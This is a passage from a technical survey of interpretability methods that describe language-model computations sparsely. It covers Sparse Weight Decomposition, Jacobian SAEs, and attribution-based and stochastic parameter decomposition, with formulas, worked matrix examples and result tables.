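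Much of this 15-fold difference follows from how SWD is built. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so each transcoder latent has 3,840 connections, and the transcoder circuit's 184,320 connections amount to 48 latents. An SWD unit at this sparsity averages 768 connections, which suggests a circuit of about 16 units. SWD thus used about a third as many units, each with about a fifth of the connections, and the transcoder was not trained to have sparse connections. SWD at this sparsity also reproduced the model less accurately than the transcoder did.

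Yan and colleagues tested the same point with two control experiments that factorised the GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense factors. One used singular value decomposition (a standard way to split a matrix into perpendicular directions), and the other used random perpendicular directions. Both needed more connections than SWD. They also needed more units in most comparisons, which is better evidence that sparse factors help, though on one task they did about as well as SWD.

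The transcoders were also at a disadvantage, since they normally replace a whole MLP. In a comparison where both methods did this, SWD factorised both matrices and kept the nonlinear function between them. SWD often needed fewer connections, but the transcoder was competitive in the number of units and in how well its circuits preserved the behaviour.

All these circuits lie inside a single matrix or MLP, while the rest of the model runs intact. Some are very small, possibly because the matrix contributes little to the task. In GPT-2, for example, three units from the variant without data preserved 96% of the model's preference on a task about completing code documentation.

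### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights, 68% fewer than before. The errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero weights further while keeping every zero in place lowered the loss to 3.44. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with almost exactly as many nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45.

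SWD used 20.6 million tokens for this, and the model trained from scratch used 2.9 billion. The comparison leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so it shows a saving in tokens only for someone who already has a dense model. The researchers also evaluated the model trained from scratch partway through its planned five billion tokens, while its number of nonzero weights was still falling. A model with 68% of its weights at zero is also far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models.

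The two models' circuits were similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuits from the model trained from scratch did almost no damage, but ablating SWD's circuits did. However, the circuits from the model trained from scratch could include only MLP neurons. One of the last two tasks is to work out which of two people receives something. Ordinary transformers do this largely with attention heads, so the search may have excluded the relevant parts.

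The extra training minimises the sparse version's error in predicting text, not its difference from GPT-2. This makes it a better language model, but it can also become less like GPT-2, the model it is supposed to describe.

### Whether sparse factors match the model's functions

Before any extra training, SWD stays closer to the dense model's mechanism than a sparse partner does. It approximates the dense model's matrices and leaves the nonlinear functions in place, so the steps of the calculation are nearly the same. The main doubt about SWD is therefore whether its units divide those steps in a meaningful way, whereas with a partner it is whether the dense model takes the same steps at all.

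A sparse factorisation can miss the right division even when it is exact. Take the earlier example of a layer that doubles the feature along (1, 1) and leaves the one along (1, −1) unchanged. Two exact factorisations of its matrix are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

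The factorisation with one unit per feature has eight nonzero entries, while the one whose units are the two input neurons has six, so a limit on nonzero entries favours the second. SWD counts connections to individual neurons and channels, and in a dense model a feature may be spread over hundreds of them. Its solver also starts from an identity matrix, so each unit initially connects to a single neuron or channel on one side. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units are not unique and can depend on the starting point, the sparsity and the text used for fitting.

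They have little evidence that the units have meanings. For the task about years, they had GPT-5.5 label six high-scoring units, using the passages that activated each one most. Four of the labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which suits the task. But the passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and most of the published excerpts seem to come from text about lobsters, which is full of measurements, dates and species names.

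Yan and colleagues also edited GPT-2 along the input direction of one unit, to make "down" more likely than "left" after "The opposite of up is". The difference between the two words' scores rose by 0.22 from 3.26, with very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. This edit gave a better tradeoff between the intended change and side effects than one using a random unit, but a worse tradeoff than one based directly on the prompt's own activation. In another test, removing one unit from an attention head redirected most of the head's attention to the first token. This was the clearest response among the 2,160 combinations of prompts, heads and pairs of units they tested.

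Some units are also easier to study separately than others. The contributions of units in an MLP's output matrix add up linearly, and they were almost uncorrelated in the layer that Yan and colleagues examined. Units in the input matrix feed into a nonlinear function together, so the effect of removing one depends on which others are active. These interactions were moderate but widespread among the 128 units with the largest effects, and a list of a unit's connections doesn't include them.

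## Sparse Jacobians between learned features

Jacobian SAEs count connections between learned features, rather than the connections to neurons and residual channels that Sparse Weight Decomposition counts. Farnik and colleagues train one SAE on the inputs of an MLP and another on its outputs, with a penalty that encourages each output latent to depend on few input latents. The language model stays fixed, so the constraint applies to a description of the model rather than the model itself. Farnik and colleagues compare the goal to readable code, where a function with five arguments is much easier to understand than one with 32,000.

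### The map between latents

Let $x$ be the MLP's input and $y = f(x)$ its output. The input SAE has an encoder $e_x$ and a decoder $d_x$, and the output SAE has $e_y$ and $d_y$. Both use the top-k rule, so $k$ latents are active on each side. The map from input latents to output latents is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k,$$

which runs from right to left. The function $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest input latents, the decoder turns them into an approximation of $x$, the MLP processes it, and the output encoder turns the result into output latents. The entry $J_{ij}$ of this map's Jacobian is the rate at which output latent $i$ changes with input latent $j$. The full loss is

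$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|.$$

The two MSE terms are the mean squared errors of the reconstructions. The penalty is the L1 norm of the Jacobian divided by $k^2$, the maximum number of nonzero entries. With $\lambda = 0$, the two SAEs train independently as ordinary SAEs.

The output SAE trains on the MLP's real outputs. Farnik and colleagues first trained it on the MLP's outputs for the input SAE's reconstructions, but these outputs shifted whenever the input SAE changed, which made training unstable.

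### Making the Jacobian affordable

With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. Farnik and colleagues compute only the entries that link active latents, since only those can be nonzero. With $k = 32$, that leaves 1,024 entries per token. An inactive output latent stays at zero under a tiny change, so its row is zero. An inactive input latent's column is zero because of the function $\tau_k$. This function doesn't alter the latents, since only $k$ of them are active, but it makes the derivative with respect to every inactive latent zero.

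Automatic differentiation would still need about $k$ backward passes per token. A closed formula replaces them:

$$J_{\text{active}} = \big(W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2\big)\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\;\big(W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}}\big).$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's two weight matrices, $z$ is the vector of its neurons' pre-activations, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function at each pre-activation. The encoder and decoder matrices include only the rows and columns of active latents. The calculation takes three matrix multiplications.

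As an example, take two active latents on each side and an MLP with three ReLU neurons. Suppose that

$$W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and that the third neuron has a bias of −5 while the others have none. If the input latents have strengths 1 and 3, the neurons' totals are 1, 6 and −1. The third neuron is inactive, so its slope is 0, and the Jacobian is

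$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output latent depends on one input latent. If a token also activated the third neuron, the Jacobian would have rows (4, 3) and (1, 2), and each output latent would depend on both input latents.

Now suppose the output SAE had learned two other directions in the same plane, turned by 45 degrees. On the token with strengths 1 and 3, its latents would have the strengths (1 + 3)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41, and the Jacobian would be

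$$J' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.71&0.71\\-0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both versions have two active latents and reconstruct the output perfectly, so the ordinary top-k SAE objective doesn't favor either. The absolute values of the Jacobian's entries add up to 2 for the identity map and about 2.83 for the rotation, so the Jacobian penalty favors the identity map. A penalty on the squared entries would not distinguish the two, because the squares add up to 2 in both cases.

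Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70m with 100 million tokens took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. The penalty therefore adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs separately.

### Earlier penalties on derivatives

Researchers had penalised derivatives before, mostly to change a model rather than describe one. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) penalised a classifier's input gradients, the derivatives of its predictions with respect to its inputs, so that it would ignore inputs that experts had marked as irrelevant. Later that year, Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, in *The Neural LASSO*, removed the need for expert annotations by applying an L1 penalty to all the input gradients:

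$$\mathcal{L} = H(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda_\nabla \big\lVert \nabla_x H(\tfrac{1}{K}, \hat{y}) \big\rVert_1 .$$

$H(y, \hat{y})$ is the cross-entropy between the labels and the predictions. $H(\tfrac{1}{K}, \hat{y})$ is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes and the predictions, so its gradient shows which inputs affect the model's certainty.

They compared this with an L1 penalty on the weights. The table gives the number of inputs that matter for an average example, meaning those whose gradient is at least a tenth of the largest. Accuracy is in brackets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

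| Data | No penalty | L1 on weights | L1 on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 49 inputs | 8 (0.943) | 5 (0.961) | 2 (0.994) |
| Income, 89 inputs | 35 (0.905) | 15 (0.910) | 9 (0.910) |
| Deaths from sepsis, 47 inputs | 35 (0.708) | 27 (0.816) | 20 (0.827) |
| Newsgroup articles, 5,000 inputs | 4,167 (0.900) | 269 (0.862) | 35 (0.820) |

In the synthetic data, the label depends on the product of two inputs, and the pair varies by region. The gradient penalty suits this structure because it lets a model use different inputs in different regions. It did badly on the newsgroup articles, probably because the evidence is spread over many words. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it reduced the number of relevant pixels only from 1,472 to 1,432 and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 79.3%.

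*Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization* (Rhodes and Lee, 2021) applied the L1 penalty to learned features. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a few latent numbers, and its generator turns them back into an image. The usual training objective acts like a penalty on the squared entries of the generator's Jacobian. When two latent directions affect the image equally strongly, that penalty is the same however they are rotated, whereas the L1 penalty favors some rotations over others. On photographs of nature, the L1 penalty produced latent numbers that each affected a small area of the image instead of all of it.

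Rhodes and Lee also distinguish a sparse Jacobian from sparse weights. A product of sparse matrices can be dense, and a network with dense weights can have a sparse Jacobian if enough of its neurons are inactive. Their method estimates the Jacobian by slightly changing one latent variable at a time, which is practical for the ten they used but not for 32,000.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses Jacobians to choose new axes for each layer's activations in a trained network. The method drops directions in which the activations hardly vary, rescales the others to equal variance, and rotates them to line up with the directions that most affect the next layer. In a small image classifier, this gave sparser interactions than a standard choice of axes, and in a network that did modular addition, it isolated the relevant features. In two language models,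 including GPT-2 Small, the interactions stayed fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. One possible reason is that the method, unlike Jacobian SAEs, allows no more features than dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition.

### Results on Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using 300 million tokens and 32 active latents on each side. An L1 penalty on the Jacobian rarely produces exact zeros, so they counted the entries above small thresholds such as 0.01. The Jacobians had far fewer large entries with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary SAEs.

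A stronger penalty makes the Jacobian sparser but reconstructions worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues looked for the strongest penalty that kept the language model's loss nearly as good as with ordinary SAEs, and chose $\lambda$ of about 0.5 for the 410-million-parameter model and 1 for the smallest. All quality measures got worse when $\lambda$ was above 1. With the same settings in every layer, reconstructions were worse in the middle layers than near the start or end of the model, so each layer may need its own $\lambda$.

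There are fewer entries above 0.01 mostly because the Jacobian became sparser, though the entries also became slightly smaller overall. Shrinking all the entries would also reduce this count, so Farnik and colleagues compared norms that emphasise different parts of the Jacobian. Halving every entry halves every norm, but shrinking only the small entries lowers the L1 norm and leaves norms dominated by the largest entries about the same.

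The latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, according to the same kind of automatic score that Heap and colleagues found unable to distinguish trained networks from random ones. The score is also computed for one latent at a time, while the method is meant to make the connections between latents understandable. Farnik and colleagues could generally interpret the pairs with the largest Jacobian entries. In one pair, both latents are active on the word pieces "didn", "couldn" and "isn" just before "'t". This connection is readable, but it mostly shows that the MLP passes on a property already in its input. Farnik and colleagues leave a fuller interpretation of such pairs to future work, and they don't use a Jacobian SAE to explain any particular behaviour of the model.

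Trained networks had much sparser Jacobians than copies with random weights. This was true with ordinary SAEs too, but the penalty widened the difference. The difference suggests that the method picks up structure the network learned, which readable latents alone can't show.

The comparison again counts entries above a threshold, though. If training only multiplied an MLP's output by 0.1, the entries would shrink and the Jacobian would look sparser, even though the structure of the calculation had not changed. Farnik and colleagues' check with norms doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the effect of the penalty. Even a measure that ignores overall scale could mislead, because stretching the activations along one output feature enlarges that feature's row of the Jacobian and leaves the other rows unchanged. The result for random networks is encouraging but should be checked with a better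 measure of sparsity.

### Whose computation becomes sparse

The map $f_s$ contains the original MLP with its weights unchanged, so it still describes the language model's computation even though the penalty changes only the SAEs. The SAEs supply the coordinates for the MLP's inputs and outputs, and the penalty selects coordinates in which this description has few connections.

The earlier layer that doubles the feature along (1, 1) and leaves the one along (1, −1) unchanged shows the difference. Written in terms of neurons and in terms of these features, its Jacobian is

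$$J_{\text{neurons}} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{features}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices describe the same layer. The absolute values add up to 4 for the neurons and 3 for the features, so the penalty favours the features. A limit on nonzero entries in a factorisation of the weights favoured the neurons. Removing weights from the model, unlike choosing between these descriptions, would change what the layer computes.

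Unlike a transcoder, a Jacobian SAE keeps the original MLP, so it can't introduce a different mechanism. It also explains less, since it can show that an output latent depends on three input latents but not how the neurons combine them.

Sparse connections also don't prove that the latents are the right ones. Any single linear map has a diagonal Jacobian under some choice of input and output directions, however dense the original matrix is. Sparsity is informative only because the same dictionary must work on many tokens and reconstruct the activations from a few latents. Even so, the penalty may favour latents for combinations. If an MLP copies colour and shape unchanged, separate latents for "blue" and "square" need two connections of strength 1, while a single "blue square" latent on each side of the MLP needs only one. Ordinary SAEs learn misleading latents for the same kind of reason,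 and Farnik and colleagues did not test whether their penalty makes absorption better or worse.

### Whether derivatives predict large changes

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change. An output latent could have a derivative of zero with respect to an input latent and still respond strongly when that input latent is switched off. The sparse graph would then omit a real dependency.

Farnik and colleagues tested this by lowering one input latent by 1, a large step given that the median active latent has a strength of 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs of latents, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted, because most of the relationships are linear. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% were linear over the range the latents normally cover, 10% were flat up to a threshold and then jumped to a straight line, and 2% had some other shape. Jacobian SAEs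 had more linear relationships than ordinary SAEs, so the penalty seems to select latents for which derivatives are more reliable.

In most of the failures, the Jacobian entry was close to zero but the output latent changed a lot. These matter most here because a near-zero entry counts as a missing connection. Typically, the input latent was just above the value at which the output latent jumps, and lowering it switched the output latent off. The top-k rule can cause such jumps because it sets a latent to zero as soon as it drops out of the $k$ largest.

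The test also covered only output latents that were already active. An inactive latent has a Jacobian entry of zero by definition, but a large change can bring it into the top $k$. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often the selection changes, using ordinary top-k SAEs on the residual stream before and after a whole transformer block. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the total change.

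Li then compared two predictions from the same derivatives. One kept the original set of active latents, as a Jacobian SAE's $k$-by-$k$ matrix does. The other predicted a new score for every latent and applied the top-k rule again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70m, the median error was 0.739 with the original set and 0.121 with the new one, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The derivatives were therefore fairly good, and most of the error came from treating the set of active latents as fixed. For a pair of SAEs without a top-k rule, keeping the original set gave an error of only 0.075.

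These results may be compatible with the 97.7% figure because each input latent is paired with 32 active output latents. If 2.3% of pairs fail and the failures are independent, all 32 predictions hold with probability $0.977^{32}$, or about 47%. About half of all interventions would then include at least one failure, even without counting latents that become active. Li's interventions were also larger, and the blocks included attention as well as an MLP.

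Some of the changes in selection may have little effect on the language model. In a test of subject-verb agreement, Li fed both predictions back into the model and measured how well they forecast its preference for the right verb. Selecting the latents again gave an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for keeping the selection fixed and 0.237 for predicting no change. When two latents swap places near the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction jumps but the model's activation doesn't, so the SAE's reconstruction error changes to make up the difference. Jacobians thus seem reliable for measuring how active latents respond to each other across an MLP, but not for listing every latent that an ablation would affect.

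### Beyond a single MLP

Farnik and colleagues' method covers one MLP at a time and doesn't cover attention, so it can't trace a circuit through a model. It also assumes the MLP design of GPT-2, whereas most recent language models use gated layers. Farnik and colleagues expect the method to be easy to extend to gated layers, where the product rule would add a second term to the formula, but they did not test whether the connections in those layers are as sparse.

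Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (*SCALAR*, 2025) compared Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones in a four-layer model of 216,000 parameters trained on Shakespeare. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by importance, kept only the strongest, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. They repeated this with more and more connections, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score means that few connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the original. The table gives the scores, in thousands, for SAEs around each MLP, using the best of 12 penalty strengths.

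| Layer | Ordinary SAEs | Jacobian SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 55.5 | 41.9 |
| 2 | 156.9 | 141.6 |
| 3 | 134.7 | 153.6 |

The penalty helped in the two middle layers and hurt in the others. Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.54%, but these scores total 348.1 and 344.0, a difference of about 1%. The improvement would be about 8% only if layers 0 and 3 kept ordinary SAEs.

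The score combines the sparsity of the connections with the quality of the reconstructions. In layer 2, the strongest penalty cut the score from 102.7 to 9.5 when the researchers measured changes from the model with all its SAE connections intact, which largely removes the effect of poor reconstructions. When they measured changes from the original model, the score rose from 156.9 to 402.7. Strong penalties can therefore make the connections very sparse, but the resulting connections describe the original model poorly. In layer 3, no penalty improved either score.

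Fillingham and colleagues also extended the closed formula to include the skip connection, which carries the residual stream around the MLP:

$$J = W_y^{\text{enc}}\,\big(I + W_2 D_\phi W_1 D_h\big)\,W_x^{\text{dec}}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, and $D_\phi$ and $D_h$ are diagonal matrices of slopes for the neurons and the normalisation step. Ordinary normalisation mixes all the channels, so its slopes don't form a diagonal matrix. The researchers fine-tuned the model to use a function that squashes each channel separately, so the description applies to the altered model.

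Attention is harder because it mixes tokens as well as channels. For a 1,024-token passage in GPT-2 Small, the full Jacobian of an attention layer would take up about 2.25 terabytes. Restricting it to 32 active latents per token would still leave up to 32,768² entries, or about a billion.

Their alternative, the Staircase SAE, lets each layer's SAE use the latents of all earlier layers along with some new ones, so a feature that the residual stream carries forward can keep the same latent. It has no Jacobian penalty and works across whole transformer blocks. Staircase SAEs scored 63% better than ordinary ones when the score was adjusted for the number of possible connections, which grows with the dictionary, but 29% worse without the adjustment. In GPT-2 Small, the adjusted score was 38.7% better, and people comparing individual latents had no clear preference for either kind.

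*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse regression to find which latents in existing SAEs depend on which others. This avoids retraining the SAEs, but it can't improve latents whose real connections are dense.

*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses the Jacobian to select directions before training an SAE. The method averages the Jacobian from one layer to the model's final layer over many prompts and keeps the directions with the largest average effect, which in Gemma 2 2B meant 1,536 of 2,304. This gives the SAE some information about what later layers use, which Chughtai and Bushnaq argue ordinary SAEs lack, but it doesn't encourage sparse connections between features. It may also discard directions that have a small average effect but matter a great deal in rare contexts. On a benchmark of how well a few latents identify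 known concepts, the selection improved results slightly when very few latents were allowed, but not when more were.

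## Decomposing weights into parts used on few inputs

Sparse Weight Decomposition limits how many neurons and channels each of its units connects to, although a dense model's features may not correspond to either. Linear parameter decomposition instead writes a trained network's weights as a sum of parts and tries to find parts such that each input needs only a few. Each part can mix any neurons and even span several layers. The network itself doesn't change, so the constraint applies to how its weights are described.

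### Weights as a sum of parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$ and look for vectors of the same length that add up to it:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c.$$

These vectors are called parameter components. It should take as few components as possible to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning it uses few directions in few layers.

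A useful component doesn't have to contain any zeros. Take again the layer that doubles the feature along (1, 1) and leaves the one along (1, −1) unchanged. Its weights split into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The part with four ones produces the entire output for an input along (1, 1), because the other part maps that input to zero. The matrix is not sparse when measured by its number of nonzero weights, but each feature needs only one part.

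Singular value decomposition (SVD) would find the same two parts, since these features are perpendicular. It fails when a layer has more features than dimensions. In the toy network that stores five features as a pentagon, the matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, so SVD gives at most two parts. A better decomposition has five parts, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is active, the part for feature 1 gives the same result as the full network, because the bias and the ReLU remove the interference that the other parts would add. Keeping some fraction of the other four parts doesn't change the result either. SVD also doesn't account for which inputs occur or what later layers do with the outputs.

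Braun and colleagues decompose a network's weights because training stores everything the network learns in them. The knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers but still correspond to one vector in parameter space. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

They also expect that requiring the parameter components to sum to the layer's weights will prevent feature splitting. If a layer only applies a linear map, a transcoder can describe it with more and more latents, each for a rarer kind of input. Parameter components that split in this way would no longer sum to the layer's weights.

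### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The method that Braun and colleagues propose, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), repeats three steps:

1. Run the original network and estimate how much its output depends on each component.
2. Add up only the components with the highest estimates, which gives a reduced set of weights $\kappa(x)$.
3. Run the network with these weights and adjust the components so that its output moves closer to the original.

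The estimate, called an attribution, comes from gradients:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

Here $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs and $i$ runs over all its weights. The inner sum approximates how much removing the component would change the output. For a network with the single output $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and the input (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so a component (3, 0) has an attribution of 3 and a component (0, 5) has an attribution of 0.

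The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big\lVert\theta^*-\sum_c P_c\Big\rVert^2+\beta\,D\big(f(x,\theta^*),f(x,\kappa(x))\big)+\alpha\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

The left-hand term, the faithfulness loss, makes the components add up to the original weights, but components can do this without being mechanistically faithful. The minimality loss measures the distance $D$ between the original output and the output from the active components alone. The simplicity loss penalises the singular values $\lambda$ of each active component's matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its directions. With $p=0.5$, singular values of 1 and 0 give a loss of 1, while two singular values of 0.5 give about 1.41. Training therefore favours low-rank matrices, which act along few directions.

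The BatchTopK rule selects the active components, fixing only their average number per input. In some experiments, the reduced network also had to match some of the original network's internal activations, because it could otherwise produce the same outputs through a different calculation.

### The argument from description length

Braun and colleagues derive these losses from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate but needlessly long. A shorter account lists only the components that each input uses. Identifying one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits. Recording its strength takes $\alpha$ bits for each rank-one piece it contains, where a rank-one piece has one input direction and one output direction. The length for one input is then

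$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\big(\log_2 C+\alpha R_c\big),$$

where $R_c$ is the component's total rank across all layers. With 1,024 components and $\alpha=8$, five active rank-one components take 5 × 18 = 90 bits. Listing the strengths of all 1,024 would take 8,192.

The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should be merged into one component. On an input that uses both pieces, they take 36 bits if separate and 26 if merged. On an input that uses only one, that piece takes 18 bits if separate, but the merged component still takes 26. Merging therefore gives a shorter description on average if more than about 44% of the inputs that use either piece use both.

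That threshold rises with $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ everything merges into the original network, and at very large values every component has rank one. The principle doesn't set $\alpha$, so the researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. The formula also counts only the bits for choosing components and recording their strengths, not the length of the components themselves. Training can't minimise the formula directly because the number of active components and their ranks are whole numbers with no useful gradient, so APD uses the top-k rule and the penalty on singular values.

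### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. One was the toy network that stores features in superposition, with either five features in two dimensions or 40 in ten. APD found one component per feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction. The components were about a tenth too short in the smaller network, probably because the simplicity loss competes with the minimality loss. This shortening resembles the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in SAEs.

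Another network had to calculate $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to help compute several functions. APD started with 130 components, to allow for some that would never become active, and learned one for each function. The researchers tested the components by removing half of them at random. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too. Some components also contained part of another function.

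When the neurons for the same task were split between two layers, the decomposition produced components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions. For a hand-built network that calculated four trigonometric functions, small changes to the settings made training the decomposition fail, and the published result is the best of many attempts.

The method was most sensitive to the number of active components allowed. In the 100-function network, an average of one input was active at a time, but Braun and colleagues allowed an average of 1.28 active components. When they allowed exactly 1, more components contained two complete functions, because batches with many active inputs forced functions to share components. At 1.28, the method spread some functions over several components. Restricting each component to rank one in every layer nearly removed this trade-off in the two-layer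 network. In a real model, nobody knows the right number in advance.

APD also requires a lot of memory and compute. Each component is as large as the network, so 10,000 components for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, would contain 1.24 trillion numbers. The attributions require a backward pass for every output, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 outputs. The attributions can also be wrong. If an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token, slightly changing its weights has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing those weights would redirect the attention.

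### Parts that cancel

Reproducing the output with a few components isn't enough to show that the others are unneeded. As with pruned circuits, two parts that contribute 3 and −3 look unnecessary if one removes them together. If $a$ and $b$ are masks that say how much of each part remains, then

$$\text{output} = 1+3a-3b,$$

which is 1 with both parts or neither, but 4 or −2 with only one.

Random masks can detect this problem. With masks $a$ and $b$, the error is $3(a-b)$. If the masks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each has a variance of 1/12, so the mean squared error is 9 × (1/12 + 1/12) = 1.5. If the two parts did nothing on this input, the error would be zero for any masks.

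Braun and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the components are separate networks, each good at one of the original model's tasks but otherwise unrelated to it. One last component equals the original weights minus all the others. The components add up to the model exactly, and one of them is enough for each input, but they don't explain how the model works. A component should therefore count as inactive only if removing all or part of it, in any combination with other inactive components, doesn't change the output. APD's attributions only estimate whether this condition holds, whereas its successor trains on the condition directly.

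### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replace the large components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents. Each matrix $W^l$ becomes a sum

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^{\top},$$

where $V^l_c$ is the direction a subcomponent reads from and $U^l_c$ the direction it writes to. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can separate features in superposition. For one of GPT-2 Small's MLP matrices, with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 124 million for an APD component. Subcomponents that are always active together can later form a full parameter component.

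A small network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance $g$, a value from 0 to 1 that says how far the current input needs it. This network sees only one number, the strength of the activations along the direction $V^l_c$. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) then draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r.$$

An importance of 1 keeps the subcomponent whole, and an importance of 0 lets the mask take any value. For example, the mask is 0.6 when $g=0.2$ and $r=0.5$. Goodfire's post *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the procedure to Jenga, in which players try to remove blocks from a tower without making it fall.

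The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_{l,c}|g^l_c(x)|^p.$$

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
- The stochastic loss compares the original output with the output when random masks apply to every matrix at once.
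- The layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal.
- The importance loss pushes every causal importance towards zero. Without it, predicting an importance of 1 for everything would be a perfect solution.

In the example of the cancelling parts, giving both parts the same importance $g$ reduces the mean squared error to $1.5(1-g)^2$. If each importance adds a penalty of $0.003g$, the total loss is lowest when both are about 0.998, so SPD correctly treats both parts as necessary.

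Splitting an SPD subcomponent in two would double the penalty, because the network would need both halves and each would have an importance near 1. By contrast, an SAE with a penalty on squared strengths could halve that penalty by replacing one latent of strength 1 with two of strength 0.5.

The importance loss also doesn't shrink the weights. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.95 can have a mask as low as 0.95, but its weights keep their full size. Training can also correct an importance value that is wrongly low, because random masks usually leave some of the subcomponent in place. APD's top-k rule gives no training signal to the components it leaves out.

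Random masks cover only a sample of the possible combinations. If a failure occurs only when 20 particular masks are each in a specific half of their range, it will appear in about one random draw in a million. A later version adds adversarial masks, chosen to do as much damage as possible.

### What the newer method recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and added harder ones. In the table, direction is the average cosine similarity to the right answer, and length is the ratio to the right length. Ideally, both are 1.

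| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Direction 0.998, length 0.893 | Direction 1.000, length 0.993 |
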